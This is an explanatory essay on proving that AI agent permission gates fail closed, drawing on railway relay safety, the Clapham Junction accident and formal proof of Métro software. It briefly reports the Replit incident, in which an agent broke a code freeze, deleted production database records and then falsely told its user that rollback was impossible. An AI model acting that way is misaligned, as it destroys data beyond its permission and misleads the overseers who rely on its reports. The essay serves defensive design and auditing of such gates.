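# Verifying that AI agent permission gates fail closed

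## What a fail-closed claim says

A permission gate is software that must approve an AI agent's action before the action takes effect. Designers often describe such gates as "fail closed", meaning that if the check breaks, the action does not run. Hardly anyone disputes this old principle, but evidence that a particular gate fails closed is much harder to find. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems for agents. Eleven ground their policies in formal methods, but none comes with a proof that it enforces those policies correctly.

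### The parts of a gate

Michael and Roesner use "agent" to mean a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software so that it can call and execute external tools. A tool call is a single request in which the model writes a function's name and arguments, and the surrounding program carries it out.

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a kettle arrived broken, and the model produces a call to refund $38 on that order. The gate holds the call before any money moves. The gate's decision point checks the call against the shop's policy, which allows refunds of up to $50 on orders delivered in the past 30 days. Its enforcement point then releases the call to the payment provider or drops it. Both parts may sit in one program, but the decision point often runs on another machine and returns its decision over a network, so many things can go wrong between the request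 and the reply.

A deployment block is a gate that stops a change, a release or a running system from reaching a live environment. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a July 2025 case in which people believed they had one. On day nine of an eleven-day build on the coding platform Replit, an agent that had been told repeatedly to observe a code freeze ran a destructive change on the production database. The change deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The freeze existed only as words in the conversation. No code stood between the agent and the production database, so there was no gate that could fail open or closed.

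### Fail closed, default deny, fail-safe

A gate fails closed if it refuses the action whenever it has no valid verdict. A valid verdict is a permit or refusal that the decision point reached by evaluating the policy for this call. The gate fails open if the action runs without a valid verdict. A vendor's default setting alone can determine which happens.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open more broadly, as falling back on an error to a state less secure than other available options. MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps support costs down. GCVE's *CWE-636* listing links 129 vulnerabilities to that entry. One concerns the agent software OpenClaw, whose handlers for the chat service Mattermost could fail open when the channel type was missing. The advisory listed for it was withdrawn as a duplicate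 of another.

Default deny, which people often confuse with fail closed, is a rule about requests that the policy does not mention. Version 3.0 of XACML, the access policy language from the standards body OASIS, distinguishes the two. An XACML decision point can return four answers, and the standard defines three kinds of enforcement point by how they handle those answers. Leaving aside the extra duties that a policy can attach to an answer, the three kinds behave as follows.

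| Answer | Meaning | Deny-biased | Permit-biased | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | The policy allows the request | runs | runs | runs |
| Deny | The policy forbids it | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| NotApplicable | No rule applies | refuses | runs | undefined |
| Indeterminate | An error prevented a decision | refuses | runs | undefined |

Default deny concerns the NotApplicable row, and fail closed concerns the Indeterminate row. A gate can have one property without the other. For example, a gate that refuses to refund gift cards because the shop's policy has no rule for them is applying default deny, but it still fails open if it issues refunds when the order database is offline. The last column matters to anyone assessing a product, because a base enforcement point can conform to the standard whether it allows or denies a request on an error.

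The table also omits the case where the decision point has crashed and returns none of the four answers. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a newer standard for traffic between the two parts, addresses this more directly by separating a denial from a failure to decide. A denial is a successful web response (status code 200) with the value "false". An error code such as 500 means that something went wrong with the request or its processing, and does not indicate whether the policy allows the action. An enforcement point that refuses only when it reads "false" will therefore run the call on a 500. It will do the same on a 401, which means that it failed to log in to the decision point, perhaps because its access token expired.

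A system is fail-safe if nobody gets hurt when it breaks. For a kettle refund, failing closed is nearly the same as failing safe, but a gate that fails closed could also block an agent from shutting a leaking valve. Failing closed also does not make a policy correct. If somebody typed $500 as the refund limit when the shop meant $50, a gate that works perfectly will approve a $400 refund.

### Four conditions

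Strictly, "fail closed" describes what a gate does without a valid verdict. Someone who relies on the claim usually wants more. The shop's owner wants to know that no refund will go out unless the shop's policy allows it, whether or not the system is working properly. That requires four conditions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The first is coverage, which means that every consequential action passes through the gate. An auditor cannot confirm this from the gate's own log, which omits any call that never reached the gate. It is better to start from the effects, for example by checking the payment provider's ledger for refunds with no matching verdict. The auditor can also list every other way to issue a refund, such as a script that holds the same payment key. In an example from UT Austin's slides, an unattended program publishes grades by calling the university's course system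 directly. Because it makes no tool call, no permission rule in the agent's settings applies.

Coverage claims should also be kept separate from claims about how well a gate decides. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance layer between robot-controlling agents and the robots' capabilities. The paper calls the layer's mediation provably complete and reports that the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions over 1,000 simulated trials. If the proof holds for the simulated system, the remaining 3.8% reached the layer and it let them through.

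"Fail closed" most directly refers to refusal, the condition that no action happens without a valid verdict. A tester can look for violations by fault injection, which means breaking a component on purpose and watching what happens. An analyst can instead try to prove that the enforcement code allows the action only through a permit. Either way, the result has to come from outside the agent, because the agent's own account can be wrong. After the Replit deletion, the agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

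Degradation covers the gate's condition over time. The gate must never permit an action because it has lost a component, restarted or used stale data. Degradation differs from refusal because a degraded gate may still return prompt, well-formed verdicts. Suppose the shop cuts its limit to $20 at noon and the gate keeps using a stored copy of the old policy until midnight. Nothing has crashed, but the gate approves every $38 refund that afternoon, and each approval looks proper. The evidence has to include restarts under bad conditions, long outages, and a measurement of how long the gate keeps applying an old rule after it has been replaced.

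The last condition is that the policy's rules match what their author intended. Checking this requires comparing the policy with some independent statement of intent, through review, worked cases or proof, because breaking components doesn't test whether the rules are right.

### Ten lines that look closed

The gate below is an invented example with common faults. Its `check` function sends the call to the decision point, which returns one result for each rule.

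```
rules = load_rules()                  # once, at start-up

def gate(call):
    results = []
    try:
        results = check(call, rules, timeout=2)
    except Exception as error:
        log(error)
    if all(r == "pass" for r in results):
        return run(call)
    return refuse(call)               # everything else
```

A reviewer could easily approve this gate. The call runs only if every rule passes it. An unfamiliar result counts as a failure, and the last line denies any remaining case. In a demonstration, the gate allows the $38 refund and blocks one for $380.

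If the decision point crashes while evaluating the $380 request, `check` raises an exception, and the program logs it and continues with `results` still empty. The next line tests whether all the results are passes. An empty list passes this test because it contains no counterexample, so the refund goes out, which breaks refusal.

A slow decision point can cause the same failure. Suppose `check` returns an empty list after two seconds without a reply, so no exception occurs and no error appears in the log. This also breaks refusal, and if the decision point stays down for an afternoon, it breaks degradation too, because the shop will refund any amount to anyone during those hours.

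The third fault occurs when the gate restarts while the policy file is unavailable, and `load_rules` returns an empty list instead of stopping the program. The decision point then evaluates requests quickly and correctly against an empty rule set, so every request passes. This violates the degradation part of the claim, and a test that only crashes or delays the decision point will miss it. MITRE lists this pattern as a separate weakness, "Non-exit on Failed Initialization", under failing open.

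Requiring at least one result before running the call would stop all three, but not a restart that loads only three of twelve rules and gets three passes. To stop that, the enforcement point must check for the expected version of the policy. Changing these lines cannot guarantee coverage, because another part of the program may call `run` directly. Nor can it guarantee the rules condition. If the policy caps each refund but not the total, ten refunds of $38 on one kettle will all pass.

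The trap with empty lists follows from standard logic, so carefully designed systems have it too. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that evolves XACML, defines a "for all" test as true on an empty collection. By default, missing data produces an empty collection rather than an error, so a rule that every approver of a large refund must be a manager is satisfied when the list of approvers is missing. The draft treats a missing policy more cautiously. A decision point with no policy to start from returns NotApplicable for every request. A deny-biased enforcement point would then refuse the request, but the draft keeps the base kind, whose behaviour on NotApplicable remains undefined.

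### Where the idea comes from

In computer security, these conditions date from the 1970s, when organisations began to share one machine among users who did not trust each other. Anderson (1972) worked with an expert panel on *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same system. Its central concept is the reference monitor, which checks every reference by a program to another program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that implements the reference monitor must be tamperproof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

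Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the day. Its hardware checked the memory references of user programs but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson's general rule was that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. Likewise, if an agent gate has a list of trusted tools that skip the check, either the check is not always invoked or those tools are part of the gate and must be verified too.

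The reference monitor model addresses coverage, and its requirement that the monitor be small makes refusal easier to verify. It largely leaves out degradation, because it assumes hardware that works properly or tolerates its own faults. Three years later, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* covered both the restart and the stale policy. Its principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, explicitly including during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also cautions against designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed.

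They credit their other relevant principle, fail-safe defaults, to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel. Despite its name, the principle is closer to default deny, meaning that access is refused unless it is explicitly permitted. The argument for it is that people are more likely to notice its mistakes. When a mechanism works by granting explicit permission, a mistake tends to refuse somebody, who then complains. If the mechanism instead looks for reasons to exclude, a mistake tends to let somebody in, and normal use may never expose it. The ten-line gate is the second kind, because it looks for a failed check and runs the call when it finds none.

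Months of uneventful service are therefore weak evidence that a gate fails closed. Failed attacks are not much stronger evidence. Anderson concluded that when a "tiger team", sent by the authorities of the time to break into their own systems, failed to break in, the security of the system was still unknown.

### Why railways

Railways offer a comparison because they have long had to show outsiders what their equipment does when it breaks. In Britain, the *Railway Regulation Act, 1842* let the Board of Trade postpone the opening of a line if its inspector reported in writing that opening would endanger the public. Under the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, the Board could order companies to install interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train routes from being set together. Rapier's *On the Fixed Signals of Railways* (1874) relates that the need for it grew with the number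 of junctions, because signals and switches could contradict each other, and that an important early remedy, at Bricklayers' Arms Junction in 1843, linked the signal controls in one frame. Railway engineers call it a right-side failure when a fault only stops traffic, as when a signal sticks at red, and a wrong-side failure when a fault leaves the system less safe, as when a signal shows green with a train standing on the line ahead. The shop's gate has a wrong-side failure if it pays $380 because the decision point crashed, and a right-side failure if it turns every customer away until somebody restarts it.

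## The vital relay, and the wiring fault at Clapham Junction

A railway signal is a permission gate for trains. In older installations, the gate's working part is a relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet. Railways have used relays since 1872 to detect whether a train is on a stretch of track. Engineers call such equipment vital, meaning that safety depends on it working correctly. The evidence behind it is unusually easy to inspect. The International Union of Railways (UIC) report *Use of Signalling Relays* (2018), written by signalling experts from several European railways, sets out the faults that engineers assume, how often each occurs and how to judge whether a circuit fails safely.

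### How current gives permission

A relay contains a coil of wire around an iron core and, close to the core, a movable piece of iron called the armature. Current in the coil magnetises the core, which pulls the armature in, and the relay has then "picked up". The armature moves a set of contacts, each of which opens or closes a separate circuit. When the current falls below a certain level, the armature drops and the contacts change back. A make contact is closed only while the relay is up, and a break contact only while it is down.

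A signal guards a stretch of track whose rails carry current from a supply to the coil of a relay. While the stretch is empty, the current reaches the coil and holds the relay up. When a train enters, its wheels and axles short the two rails together, so the relay drops. One of the relay's make contacts sits in a second circuit, which allows the signal to show yellow or green. When the relay is down, that contact is open and the signal turns red.

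A driver therefore gets a green light only if current has flowed through the whole chain. If the supply fails, a wire breaks or the coil burns out, the relay drops just as it would for a train, which is a right-side failure. In the relay circuit, unlike in the ten-line refund gate, a missing input has the same effect as a refusal.

The principle does not cover the red lamp, which itself needs current. UIC treats the stop aspect as an exception that the circuit has to check. One method lets the signal at the start of a route show "proceed" only while the signal at the end of the route shows "stop". If a signal goes dark anyway, the last safeguard is a rule for drivers. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) quotes the British Rail rule book, which told them to treat a missing stop signal as a signal at danger.

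### Making the relay let go

All this depends on the armature dropping when the current stops. It can stay up if a lightning strike or a heavy current welds two contacts together, if the core keeps some of its magnetism, or if the mechanism jams.

Designers have tried to stop relay contacts from welding since at least 1890, when the Hall Signal Company built a relay whose armature used an ivory pin to push the contact spring, partly to prevent or reveal welding by lightning. The usual remedy now is to use contacts that contain carbon. Research cited by UIC found that metal contacts with more than about 5% carbon hardly weld, and recommends at least 15% for sintered contacts and 40% for impregnated ones. UIC's *Signalling relays* (2004), a short specification for member railways, gives silver-carbon as its example of a suitable material, but also accepts other constructions that prevent welding,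 such as a fuse or several contacts in series.

To guard against leftover magnetism, the specification requires an air gap of at least 0.1 mm between the armature and the core when the relay is up, throughout the relay's service life. Its main protection against jamming is the armature's weight. In the most trusted relays, the armature must fall under its own weight when the current stops. A return spring may speed the fall and press the break contacts together, but the design may not rely on the spring to open the make contacts. Newer European and international standards allow only gravity to drop the armature in these relays. A spring can weaken or snap over the decades. Gravity helps only if the relay is upright, though, and UIC's experts list a relay mounted at 90 or 180 degrees among the faults to consider.

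Signalling relays also have forcibly guided contacts. A mechanical link joins the contacts so that a make contact and a break contact can never be closed at the same time. If a make contact welds shut, no break contact can close, even when the coil has no power. If a break contact stays closed, no make contact can close, even at one and a half times the normal supply voltage. The link has to keep working when individual parts wear out or break. A closed break contact is therefore good evidence, which other circuits can use, that every make contact on the relay is open.

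### A trusted relay or a checked one

UIC's specification divides signalling relays into two types. A type N ("non-proved") relay meets all the safety conditions by itself. Its contacts do not weld and its armature falls under its own weight, so the surrounding circuit need not check that it has dropped. A type C relay's contacts may weld, so it relies on the circuit to confirm in operation that it has dropped, a check engineers call the drop test.

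In a typical drop test, the next circuit in the sequence draws its current through a break contact of the relay under test. If that relay picks up to permit one train's movement and then sticks, its break contact stays open, so the next circuit gets no current and the next permission is never given. Forced guidance makes this test reliable, because without it a break contact might close while a welded make contact was still passing current.

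The drop test finds a stuck relay only when the next step needs it, and until then the relay stays in the permissive position. The designer has to show that this delay is harmless. Some relays cannot be tested this way in normal operation, so maintenance staff must check them.

Type N relays are larger and slower than type C relays, and they use more power. Type C relays typically need 20% to 50% more contacts for the same function, because the checks use some of them. UIC reports that railways in German-speaking countries mostly chose type C, while type N is very common elsewhere. The long service of both types suggests that either approach can work, provided that nobody puts a type C relay into a circuit designed for type N. UIC's list of faults includes fitting the wrong relay.

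Software has no counterpart to an armature that falls under its own weight. An agent gate relies on code running correctly to refuse an action, and a crash that leaves the gate without a verdict may also stop that code. The gate is therefore closer to a type C relay, and supporting a claim that it fails closed requires continually checking that it still refuses.

### The faults that engineers assume

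UIC's experts sort the assumed faults into seven groups. For each fault they give the possible consequence, the resulting hazard and whether it matters for type N, type C or both. The examples below come from their list.

| Group | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | A make contact stays permanently closed | wrong-side |
| Relay system | The armature does not drop because the relay is mounted at the wrong angle | wrong-side |
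| Insulation | Old insulation turns brittle and lets in a stray feed | possibly wrong-side |
| Power supply | The supply to a track circuit cuts out briefly | possibly wrong-side |
| Maintenance | A technician fits a relay with the wrong contacts | wrong-side |
| Environment | Rodents gnaw through a cable's insulation | possibly wrong-side |
| Other components | A capacitor fails | none, only a malfunction |

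The brief power cut is a fault of degradation in a device that refuses correctly. When a train passes over a track circuit, the relay drops and then picks up again, and the interlocking may then release the route because the train appears to have gone. A short interruption of the supply produces the same sequence while the train stands still. The relay works correctly throughout, but its recovery falsely indicates that the train has gone. UIC's remedy is to monitor the supply and block the release of routes after an interruption.

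The list can include only hazards that UIC's experts thought of, and they say it is not exhaustive. They derived the contact and relay groups partly by working backwards from the 2004 specification, assigning a hazard to each existing requirement. This explains why each safeguard exists, but it is unlikely to reveal a fault that has no safeguard yet. The environmental entries, which include cockroaches, silicone cleaning products and threads of tin that grow between conductors, seem to come more from long experience.

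### Checking a circuit fault by fault

UIC recommends applying the list with a procedure from Mü 8004, a German rulebook for signalling. The inspector takes one circuit and one fault and asks whether the fault causes a dangerous malfunction. If so, the designer must change the circuit. If not, the inspector asks whether the fault would reveal itself, either through an indication or because some function stops working. A fault that reveals itself needs no further analysis.

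If the fault stays hidden, the inspector asks whether a manual inspection would find it. If not, the inspector keeps the fault in the circuit for the rest of the analysis, adds a second fault, and starts again from the first question. Even a harmless fault needs this further analysis if nobody can detect it, because the circuit may run with it for years. A detectable fault must be found before a second independent fault could realistically occur.

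Engineers leave some faults out of the procedure because they argue that these faults cannot happen. Signalling engineers call this fault exclusion, and UIC lists the accepted grounds for it. An exclusion may rest on a natural property such as gravity, on a property that engineers agree to treat as permanent (such as magnetism in a part that will not be struck), or on construction, as with forced guidance. It may also rest on agreed operating conditions, such as limits on temperature, humidity and vibration. As a rule of thumb, the resulting hazard should have a probability far below 10⁻¹³ for each train journey at risk.

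An exclusion is valid only while its conditions hold. Forced guidance, for example, is mechanically guaranteed unless an overloaded contact gets hot enough to deform the plastic parts that do the guiding. UIC also cautions that a fault expected once in several million years may happen tomorrow.

### One small circuit in numbers

UIC's calculation uses a circuit in which three wires connect a supply to a contact, the contact to a relay coil, and the coil back to the supply. The contact closes when a movement is safe, and the relay then picks up and permits it. UIC calls this a normally open circuit because no current flows at rest.

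Appendix D of the report gives failure rates per 24 hours for wires and coils, which fail with time, and per operation for contacts and armatures, which fail with use. An armature, for instance, fails to drop in 2 of every billion operations and fails to pick up in 10. UIC assumes 100 operations a day. The table also gives its sum as the expected number of failures in a billion days.

| Fault | Failures per billion days | Side |
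|---|---|---|
| Armature does not pick up | 1,000 | right |
| Coil breaks | 210 | right |
| Contact does not close | 200 | right |
| One of the three wires breaks | 15 | right |
| Coil short-circuits | 3 | right |
| First or second wire touches the negative supply | 1 | right |
| Return wire touches the first or second wire | 1 | right |
| **Total right-side** | **1,430** | |
| Armature does not drop | 200 | wrong |
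| Contact does not open | 2 | wrong |
| First and second wires touch, bypassing the contact | 0.5 | wrong |
| Stray positive feed reaches the second wire | 0.5 | wrong |
| **Total wrong-side** | **203** | |

The circuit fails on the right side about seven times as often as on the wrong side, a smaller margin than the term "fail-safe" suggests. One circuit would fail wrong-side about once in 13,500 years, so an installation with a thousand such circuits would have a wrong-side failure every 13 or 14 years. Nearly all of the danger comes from the armature failing to drop, which is the fault the drop test is meant to find.

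For a type N relay, safety calculations normally set two of the wrong-side rates to zero, because the relay is trusted to release and its contacts to open. Only the touching wires and the stray feed remain, which together cause one failure per billion days. The thousand-circuit installation would then have a wrong-side failure about once every 2,700 years. The right-side total stays at 1,430, so the better relay makes the railway safer but does not reduce delays.

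A normally closed circuit, such as a track circuit, has the same parts but carries current at rest, and its relay drops to report something. The same faults occur at the same rates, but their consequences are reversed. The 1,430 failures that leave the relay down now cause false reports of a train, and the 203 that leave it up cause trains to go undetected. UIC concludes that designers should use normally open circuits to permit a movement and normally closed ones to monitor or forbid it. In both cases the relay is more likely to fail down, so the designer has to make "down" the safe state. Where a normally closed circuit also helps to permit a movement, as a track circuit does, UIC asks for further safeguards, such as type N relays or a check that a train occupies successive sections in the right order.

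Adding a second contact does not always reduce the wrong-side rate. With a type C relay, the rate remains at about 200, because a stuck armature makes both contacts irrelevant. With a type N relay and both contacts on the same side of the coil, the rate remains at 1, because one stray feed close to the coil bypasses them both. If the designer puts one contact on each side of the coil, two separate wiring faults must occur together, and the calculated probability falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ a day. The second figure is the product of two small probabilities, so it assumes that the faults are independent. A common-mode fault, such as a flood or a wrong drawing, could cause both.

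The input figures are uncertain. They come from laboratory work on type C relays done about 40 years before the report. Field records show lower rates, and UIC considers it justifiable to divide the relay figures by ten. This would reduce the wrong-side total to about 21, of which the wiring would account for 1. UIC found only scattered data for type N relays, so the zeros in the calculation are based on confidence in the design rather than a measured rate. UIC also left out data that manufacturers or railways regard as commercially sensitive.

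### What supports the claim

The case for a vital relay begins with its physics and construction, which justify excluding some faults altogether. Tests on each relay type then check for the properties this argument relies on. The 2004 specification requires ten million mechanical movements and two million movements of the contacts under load. Over that mechanical life, the current at which the relay drops may fall by no more than 15%. The tester measures this current after magnetising the relay with two and a half times its normal current, to check that the relay still drops after long wear and an attempt to magnetise it permanently. The contacts must also hold their position under vibration.

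None of this covers the circuit a railway puts the relay in. To check the circuit, engineers rely on the fault-by-fault analysis and on inspection before it enters service. UIC wants somebody who did not develop the circuit to inspect it. The inspector simulates assumed failures, interrupts the track-circuit supply and checks the wiring for damaged insulation, solder bridges and remnants of wire. Staff usually sign for any tool that simulates outside equipment, because a tool left in the circuit could keep simulating a clear line.

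Periodic tests and field records cover what happens afterwards. Wire insulation deteriorates after 15 to 20 years, usually on the violet and red wires first. Railways learned this from maintenance and could not have learned it by testing new relays. A railway's safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, needs all these kinds of evidence because each covers faults that the others miss.

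### Clapham Junction, 1988

At about 08:10 on Monday 12 December 1988, a crowded train from Poole ran into the back of a stationary train from Basingstoke in a cutting near Clapham Junction station in London. The Poole train then struck an empty train coming the other way. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500, 69 of them seriously. Every signal the Poole train's driver passed had given permission to proceed.

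The last of those signals, WF138, had entered service two weeks earlier as part of a large resignalling scheme. Two track circuits beyond it, DL and then DM, controlled what it showed. In the old wiring, a wire ran straight from a fuse to the DM relay. The new design routed the current through a contact of the DL relay first, so a train on either track circuit would turn the signal red. On Sunday 27 November a senior technician had to connect the new wires and remove the old one.

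He connected the new wires but left the old one attached at the fuse. He disconnected it at the relay end and pushed it aside without cutting it back or securing it. The wire touched nothing, so it did not affect the signal. On Sunday 11 December the same technician returned to replace a neighbouring relay in an unrelated job. The work disturbed the old wire, leaving its bare end in contact with its former terminal.

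Current could now reach the DM relay's contact from the fuse without passing through the DL relay. A train entering DL still shorted out the track circuit and opened the DL contact, but this no longer affected the signal, which turned red only when the train reached DM. This is the fault in the small circuit above where two wires touch and bypass the contact, which has a rate of half a failure per billion days.

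The relays' design was almost as old as the century, but Hidden, the barrister who led the public inquiry, found that neither their design nor their age contributed to the accident. Engineers who reached the scene that morning looked through the clear case of a relay beside the track and saw that it was still up, although three trains stood on the line it should have protected. It had 43.5 volts across its coil. The relay was responding correctly to the current that reached it, and the wiring in its cabinet matched the diagrams. The signal was still yellow, and another train had already passed it and stopped about 60 yards behind the wreck.

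About 28 trains went through the cutting that morning before the Basingstoke train. Most were far enough apart that the signal would have been green anyway. Several drivers saw the previous signal change from green to yellow as they approached, but they assumed the signalman had a reason, and none reported it. A British Rail signal engineer told the inquiry that this was reasonable, and Hidden preferred his evidence to that of a driving instructor who wavered. A fault can thus persist through a busy morning of normal use, even when it produces visible signs. The Basingstoke driver saw WF138 turn red in front of him and stopped at the next signal to telephone the signalman, which left his train on the one stretch where WF138 could not protect it.

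The new wiring should have had an independent check before the line reopened on 27 November. In the government's statement to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1989), the minister said that routine checks could and should have found the faulty work, but that nobody had checked the wiring. According to RAILTARGET, a rail news site, a wire count would probably have found the fault. In a wire count, a tester compares the number of wires on each terminal with the number on the drawing.

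A purely functional test on 27 November, with the DL relay down and somebody watching the signal, would probably have passed, because the loose end was not yet touching anything. Counting the wires at the fuse would have shown one too many, whether or not the extra wire was doing any harm that day. Under the fault-by-fault procedure, the leftover wire was not dangerous by itself and had no visible effect, but a manual inspection could find it. The procedure allows the analysis to stop there, on the assumption that the inspection takes place.

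The accident also bears on fault exclusion. According to UIC, safety cases usually assume short circuits in outdoor cables but exclude them in the wiring inside a signal box. The leftover wire that defeated WF138 made contact inside the relay room. Excluding such faults assumes that the wiring matches the drawing, so it depends on the count that nobody made. A second DL contact on the other side of the coil would have offered some protection, because the leftover wire could have bypassed only one of the two. UIC now regards switching both sides as the state of the art for most outdoor equipment, especially on electrified lines.

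The closest equivalent for an agent gate is a coverage failure, which fault injection on the gate itself would not find. The auditor's list of other ways to issue a refund serves the same purpose as a wire count. The fault at Clapham Junction is a reason to redo that list after any nearby work, even work unrelated to the gate.

Hidden's inquiry led to 93 recommendations, which RAILTARGET describes as covering quality management, independent safety audits, training and radios between drivers and signalmen. One called for a single identified person to be responsible for each new works scheme as a whole. These measures act on the people who install and test equipment, which is where the failure lay, but they need continual upkeep. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), a report by Britain's rail accident investigator, RAIB, on a 2017 collision, found that a project decision to secure a set of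 points in the correct position had never taken effect. It also found that Network Rail and some of its contractors had not properly managed the competence of the staff who designed and tested the signalling works. RAIB noted similarities with Clapham Junction and was concerned that the industry was forgetting some of the lessons.

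## Proved signalling software: Paris Métro line 14 and British interlocking data

A relay circuit has few enough parts that an inspector can consider each possible fault in turn. Software that supervises trains can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a mistake in one of them may matter only for a rare combination of train positions. The Paris transport operator RATP faced this problem in the late 1980s with SACEM, a speed supervision system for the suburban line RER A. In *B : Une méthode de développement de logiciels sûrs*, a set of slides from RATP's safety software workshop, Pelhate (2001) recalls that the engineers could not be certain their tests were sufficient. They restated the specification in mathematical form and proved the software against it. This work exposed about 20 errors in design or code and delayed the opening by a year.

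ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, relate that RATP had turned for help to Jean-Raymond Abrial, whose approach grew into the B method. RATP then asked for B on line 14, a new driverless métro line that opened in October 1998.

### From an invariant to code

A program in B begins as an abstract description of data, the operations that may change it, and an invariant, which is a statement about the data that must always hold. The description gives the permitted results of each operation but not how to compute them. Engineers then refine it in one or more steps, replacing mathematical sets with arrays and open choices with definite instructions, until a translator can turn the result into ordinary code. At every step, a tool generates proof obligations, which are small theorems that must be true if the step is correct.

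Take a line divided into blocks, where a computer grants each train the blocks it may occupy. Write held(t) for the set of blocks that train t holds. The invariant is that two trains never hold the same block:

```
for all trains t and u, if t ≠ u then held(t) ∩ held(u) = ∅
```

One operation handles a request by train t for block b.

```
request(t, b):
    either   answer no and change nothing
    or       provided that no train holds b,
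             add b to held(t) and answer yes
```

The obligation is to show that if the invariant holds before the operation, it holds afterwards. Answering "no" changes nothing, so that case is immediate. After a "yes", the prover must show for every other train u that

```
(held(t) ∪ {b}) ∩ held(u) = ∅
```

This splits into two claims. The first is that the blocks t already held do not overlap with those of u, which is the old invariant. The second is that block b is not in held(u), which is true because the operation returns "yes" only if no train holds b. If the engineer forgets that condition, the prover cannot prove the second claim and stops with an unproved goal that points to the mistake. The argument covers any number of trains and blocks, whereas a tester would find the mistake only by trying a request for a block that another train already holds.

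A further obligation concerns the starting state. If no train holds any block at the start, the invariant is true.

The next step replaces the sets with an array called `owner`, which has one entry for each block and uses 0 for a free block. The engineer also writes a linking statement: owner[b] equals t exactly when b is in held(t), and equals 0 exactly when no train holds b. The code becomes:

```
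if owner[b] = 0 then
    owner[b] := t ;  answer := yes
else
    answer := no
```

The proof must now show that the abstract operation could have done whatever the code does, and that the linking statement still holds afterwards. If the programmer tests `owner[b+1]` by mistake, the code could return "yes" for an occupied block, where the abstract operation allows only "no", so the proof fails.

Code that always returns "no" would pass all these obligations. It would stop the line, which is a right-side failure, and the first test run would reveal it. The proof establishes only safety because the invariant covers nothing else.

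The shop's refund gate would produce proof obligations of the same form. If the invariant caps the total refunded on each order but an operation checks only the size of each refund, one of those obligations cannot be proved. The failed proof would expose the flaw behind the ten $38 refunds on one kettle before the gate handled any calls.

A specification that repeats the code is worthless for this purpose, because the proof would compare the code with itself. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers avoid this in train protection software. The engineers write a specification that allows several acceptable results, as in the toy request, and put the algorithm only in the implementation.

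### The figures for line 14

*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), named after the line 14 project, presented the line as a successful application of B in a large project. The line's safety software locates trains, supervises their speed, grants them permission to move and brakes them automatically, and the line was designed to run trains 85 seconds apart. According to Pelhate, this safety-critical core consists of 1,150 B components, which RATP's suppliers translated into 86,000 lines of Ada code. The table compares line 14 with two other B developments, using figures from ter Beek and colleagues for the Roissy airport shuttle and from Lecomte and colleagues for a typical on-board train protection program.

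| Software | Lines of B | Proof obligations | Share needing a person | Number needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | 115,000 | 27,800 | 8.1% | about 2,250 |
| Roissy airport shuttle | 183,000 | 43,610 | 3.3% | about 1,440 |
| Typical train protection program | 101,000 | 23,000 | 17% | about 3,900 |

The automatic prover proved the rest. People still had to guide the proofs of 8.1% of the theorems, more than two thousand small ones, though Pelhate says software developed in B costs about the same as software built and validated conventionally.

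Programmers ran no unit tests on the safety-critical components of line 14 or the Roissy shuttle, because proofs replaced them. Integration and whole-system tests remained. Lecomte and colleagues report that these tests found no bugs in line 14's proved software, and neither did on-site testing or more than twenty years of operation. They work for ClearSy, which makes Atelier B, the tool that generated and proved the obligations, so they have an interest in the result. Uneventful service is weak evidence, as it is for an agent gate. The clean test results before opening count for more, because testers were looking for errors and the comparable exercise on SACEM had found about 20 in software already checked by conventional methods.

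### Outside the proof

Pelhate limits B to sequential code that runs without interruption, which excludes real-time behaviour and the underlying system software. Also excluded are the parts of a train's software that engineers consider unrelated to safety, which amount to 110,000 handwritten lines in Lecomte and colleagues' typical program. Someone must show that those lines cannot interfere with the proved ones.

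The proof also assumes that the specification is correct. The toy invariant concerns a table in the computer's memory, which may not match where the trains are. If the computer restarts with an empty table while four trains are on the line, the invariant holds, but the computer will approve the next request for an occupied block. To prevent this, the specification must relate the table to the trains' physical positions. Proving theorems about the table alone will not reveal that this relation is missing.

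On line 14, tests of the integrated system had to catch such mistakes. Engineers have since developed Event-B, an extension of B that models trains, equipment and procedures together with the software. Ter Beek and colleagues describe its use on a controller that Alstom, the French train and signalling manufacturer, builds for métro lines. The original B proof guaranteed that the controller's software matched its specification, but not that the algorithm kept trains apart. The new models therefore linked each train's actual position to the protective zone the software calculated around it. In similar work for RATP, engineers wrote out the safety argument in ordinary language before formalising it. This often exposed unstated assumptions, and the proof then identified the smallest set the argument needed.

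The proof tool can also be wrong. In the typical project, engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules to help it, and a false rule could let it accept a false obligation. The tool proved 85% of these rules automatically, leaving about 450 for people to prove by hand. ClearSy later built a framework for proving and reviewing such rules and producing a report for the safety case.

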